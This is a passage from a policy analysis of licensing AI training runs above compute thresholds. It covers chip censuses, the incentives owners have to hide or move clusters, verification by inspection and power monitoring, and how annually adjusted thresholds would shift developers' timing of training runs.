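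Undeclared clusters are harder to deal with, because a better form won't persuade owners who don't want to file. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips worth $625 million and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a later government will seize every declared cluster. Declaring then has an expected cost of about $31 million. If the fine for hiding is $50 million and inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding the chips, hiding has an expected cost of only $5 million. The company would declare only if it thought the chance of detection was above about 62 per cent.

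Inspectors looking for AI chips would have a better starting point than those looking for rifles, because few companies make advanced chips and a large cluster uses a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a central register of who owns each chip and where it is, which Scher and colleagues would compile using supply-chain tracking, power monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They consider voluntary declaration insufficient because some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

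A better clause lets the licence office draw up the first list from sales records and ask owners to correct it. An owner that registers late, but before inspectors find it, pays a small charge, whereas in Illinois filing late could look like admitting an offence. The law could also forbid sellers to supply unregistered buyers, so a company that hid its chips could not openly buy more.

### Where chemicals and fisheries are poor guides

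A licence with a threshold of 10^26 operations would affect perhaps five to ten developers, whereas 65,000 companies pre-registered chemicals. Officials are therefore unlikely to be flooded with forms and could visit every applicant. But each company would have more influence over the transition terms. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. Such commitments give a company a very strong reason to lobby for an exemption for existing clusters.

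The number of owners covered grows quickly as the threshold falls. Many universities and ordinary companies could have more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, the treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster. At the speed and use assumed earlier, 16 chips take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. A secret run large enough to break the treaty's ban would be very slow under this limit, but smaller runs without approval would not. The limit would also leave many owners unsure whether their machines counted, and they might file just in case, as happened with chemicals.

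Look-back dates become unfair sooner in a fast-growing industry. The training compute of leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler. Even if a company's stock of chips only doubled each year, a three-year-old census would cover just an eighth of its current stock. The whiting fishery used catch records that were seven years old when its quotas began, but the AI industry could hardly use records that old. The census might decide shares for the first year or two, with an auction for later capacity. Repeating the census every year would restart the rush, because companies would buy chips before each count.

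Unlike a clam bed, hardware can also be moved out of the country. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips in such servers weigh roughly 160 tonnes, or two or three planeloads. A long notice period gives owners time to move them. Owners may not need to move their chips, because they could rent others abroad, as Chinese companies have done. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China.

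To reach developers that train abroad, a licence can cover any model they train, wherever the chips are, or any model they sell in the home market. It would still have little power over a foreign developer that sold nothing there. The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a chip export bill in the US Congress, would require licences for re-exporting certain chips and for transferring them within a foreign country, which would help officials trace the chips. International agreements could close more of the gap, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it is hard to protect export arrangements against a country that later decides to break them.

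Secrecy makes both the census and the count of operations harder. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates of training compute for only some leading models, because developers do not publish the data. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can check how long a customer used its chips. When a developer owns its data centre, no outside company can make that check, so the office would need meter readings and access to the site. Developers may resist for good reasons, since a list of where the most valuable chips are could help thieves and foreign intelligence agencies.

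Governments might also hide their own clusters. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state facilities exist yet, but think this could change. A national licence office would probably have no power over its own country's military, so the draft treaty relies partly on each side's intelligence services.

### When the threshold changes every year

A fixed threshold gradually covers less of what it was meant to cover, because developers learn to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third each year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives an estimate that better methods have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. A level of ability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years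 on the first estimate, and 6 × 10^24 on the second.

The hardware side of a licence would also become outdated. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, considers only specialised AI chips and leaves consumer graphics chips for later research. Scher and colleagues warn that if efficiency kept improving threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough. No register could reasonably include them all.

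Regulators may also have reason to raise a threshold if experience shows that models just above it are fairly harmless. Heim and Koessler add that as computing gets cheaper, smaller developers cross a fixed threshold, which makes the rules more burdensome and oversight more expensive. Regulators may therefore need to move the threshold in either direction.

The two US bills based on compute differ in how the threshold could change. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the secretary of the new department would adjust it annually. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* calls this an "adaptable and rolling threshold". Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could only propose a change, and both houses of Congress would have to approve it. A threshold that needs a vote would create fewer deadlines but might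 stay out of date for years.

Each scheduled change to the licence threshold acts as a new start date, because developers will bring some runs forward before a fall and delay others until after a rise. Suppose the threshold falls from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25 on 1 January 2031, and a developer is planning a run of 5 × 10^25 for February. The run takes the example cluster about 14 days, so the developer can avoid the licence by starting in mid-December. If the threshold is due to double instead, a developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10^26 for November will put it off until January.

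Smaller steps would reduce both effects. A threshold that falls to a third of its level over a year in equal monthly steps drops by about 9 per cent each month. Starting a month early would help only developers whose runs are no more than about 9 per cent below the current threshold, whereas a single yearly step would reward an early start for any run between a third of the threshold and the full threshold. If the government published the formula in advance, developers could work out the threshold for any month.

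Under a published formula, officials could not respond quickly to a sudden advance in training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The secretary could keep the power to cut the threshold in an emergency, but developers just below it would then have a reason to apply for licences in case the secretary used that power.

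The government also has to choose which day's threshold applies to a training run that lasts several months. Using the threshold on the day training begins lets developers know in advance whether they need a licence, but it rewards early starts. Using the threshold on the day of release removes that reward, but a developer may find that a model it trained without a licence now needs one. The government could instead use the first day's threshold to decide whether a developer needs permission to train, and the release day's threshold to decide whether the model needs a safety evaluation. A developer that started early would avoid the wait for a training licence but would still have to pass the evaluation.
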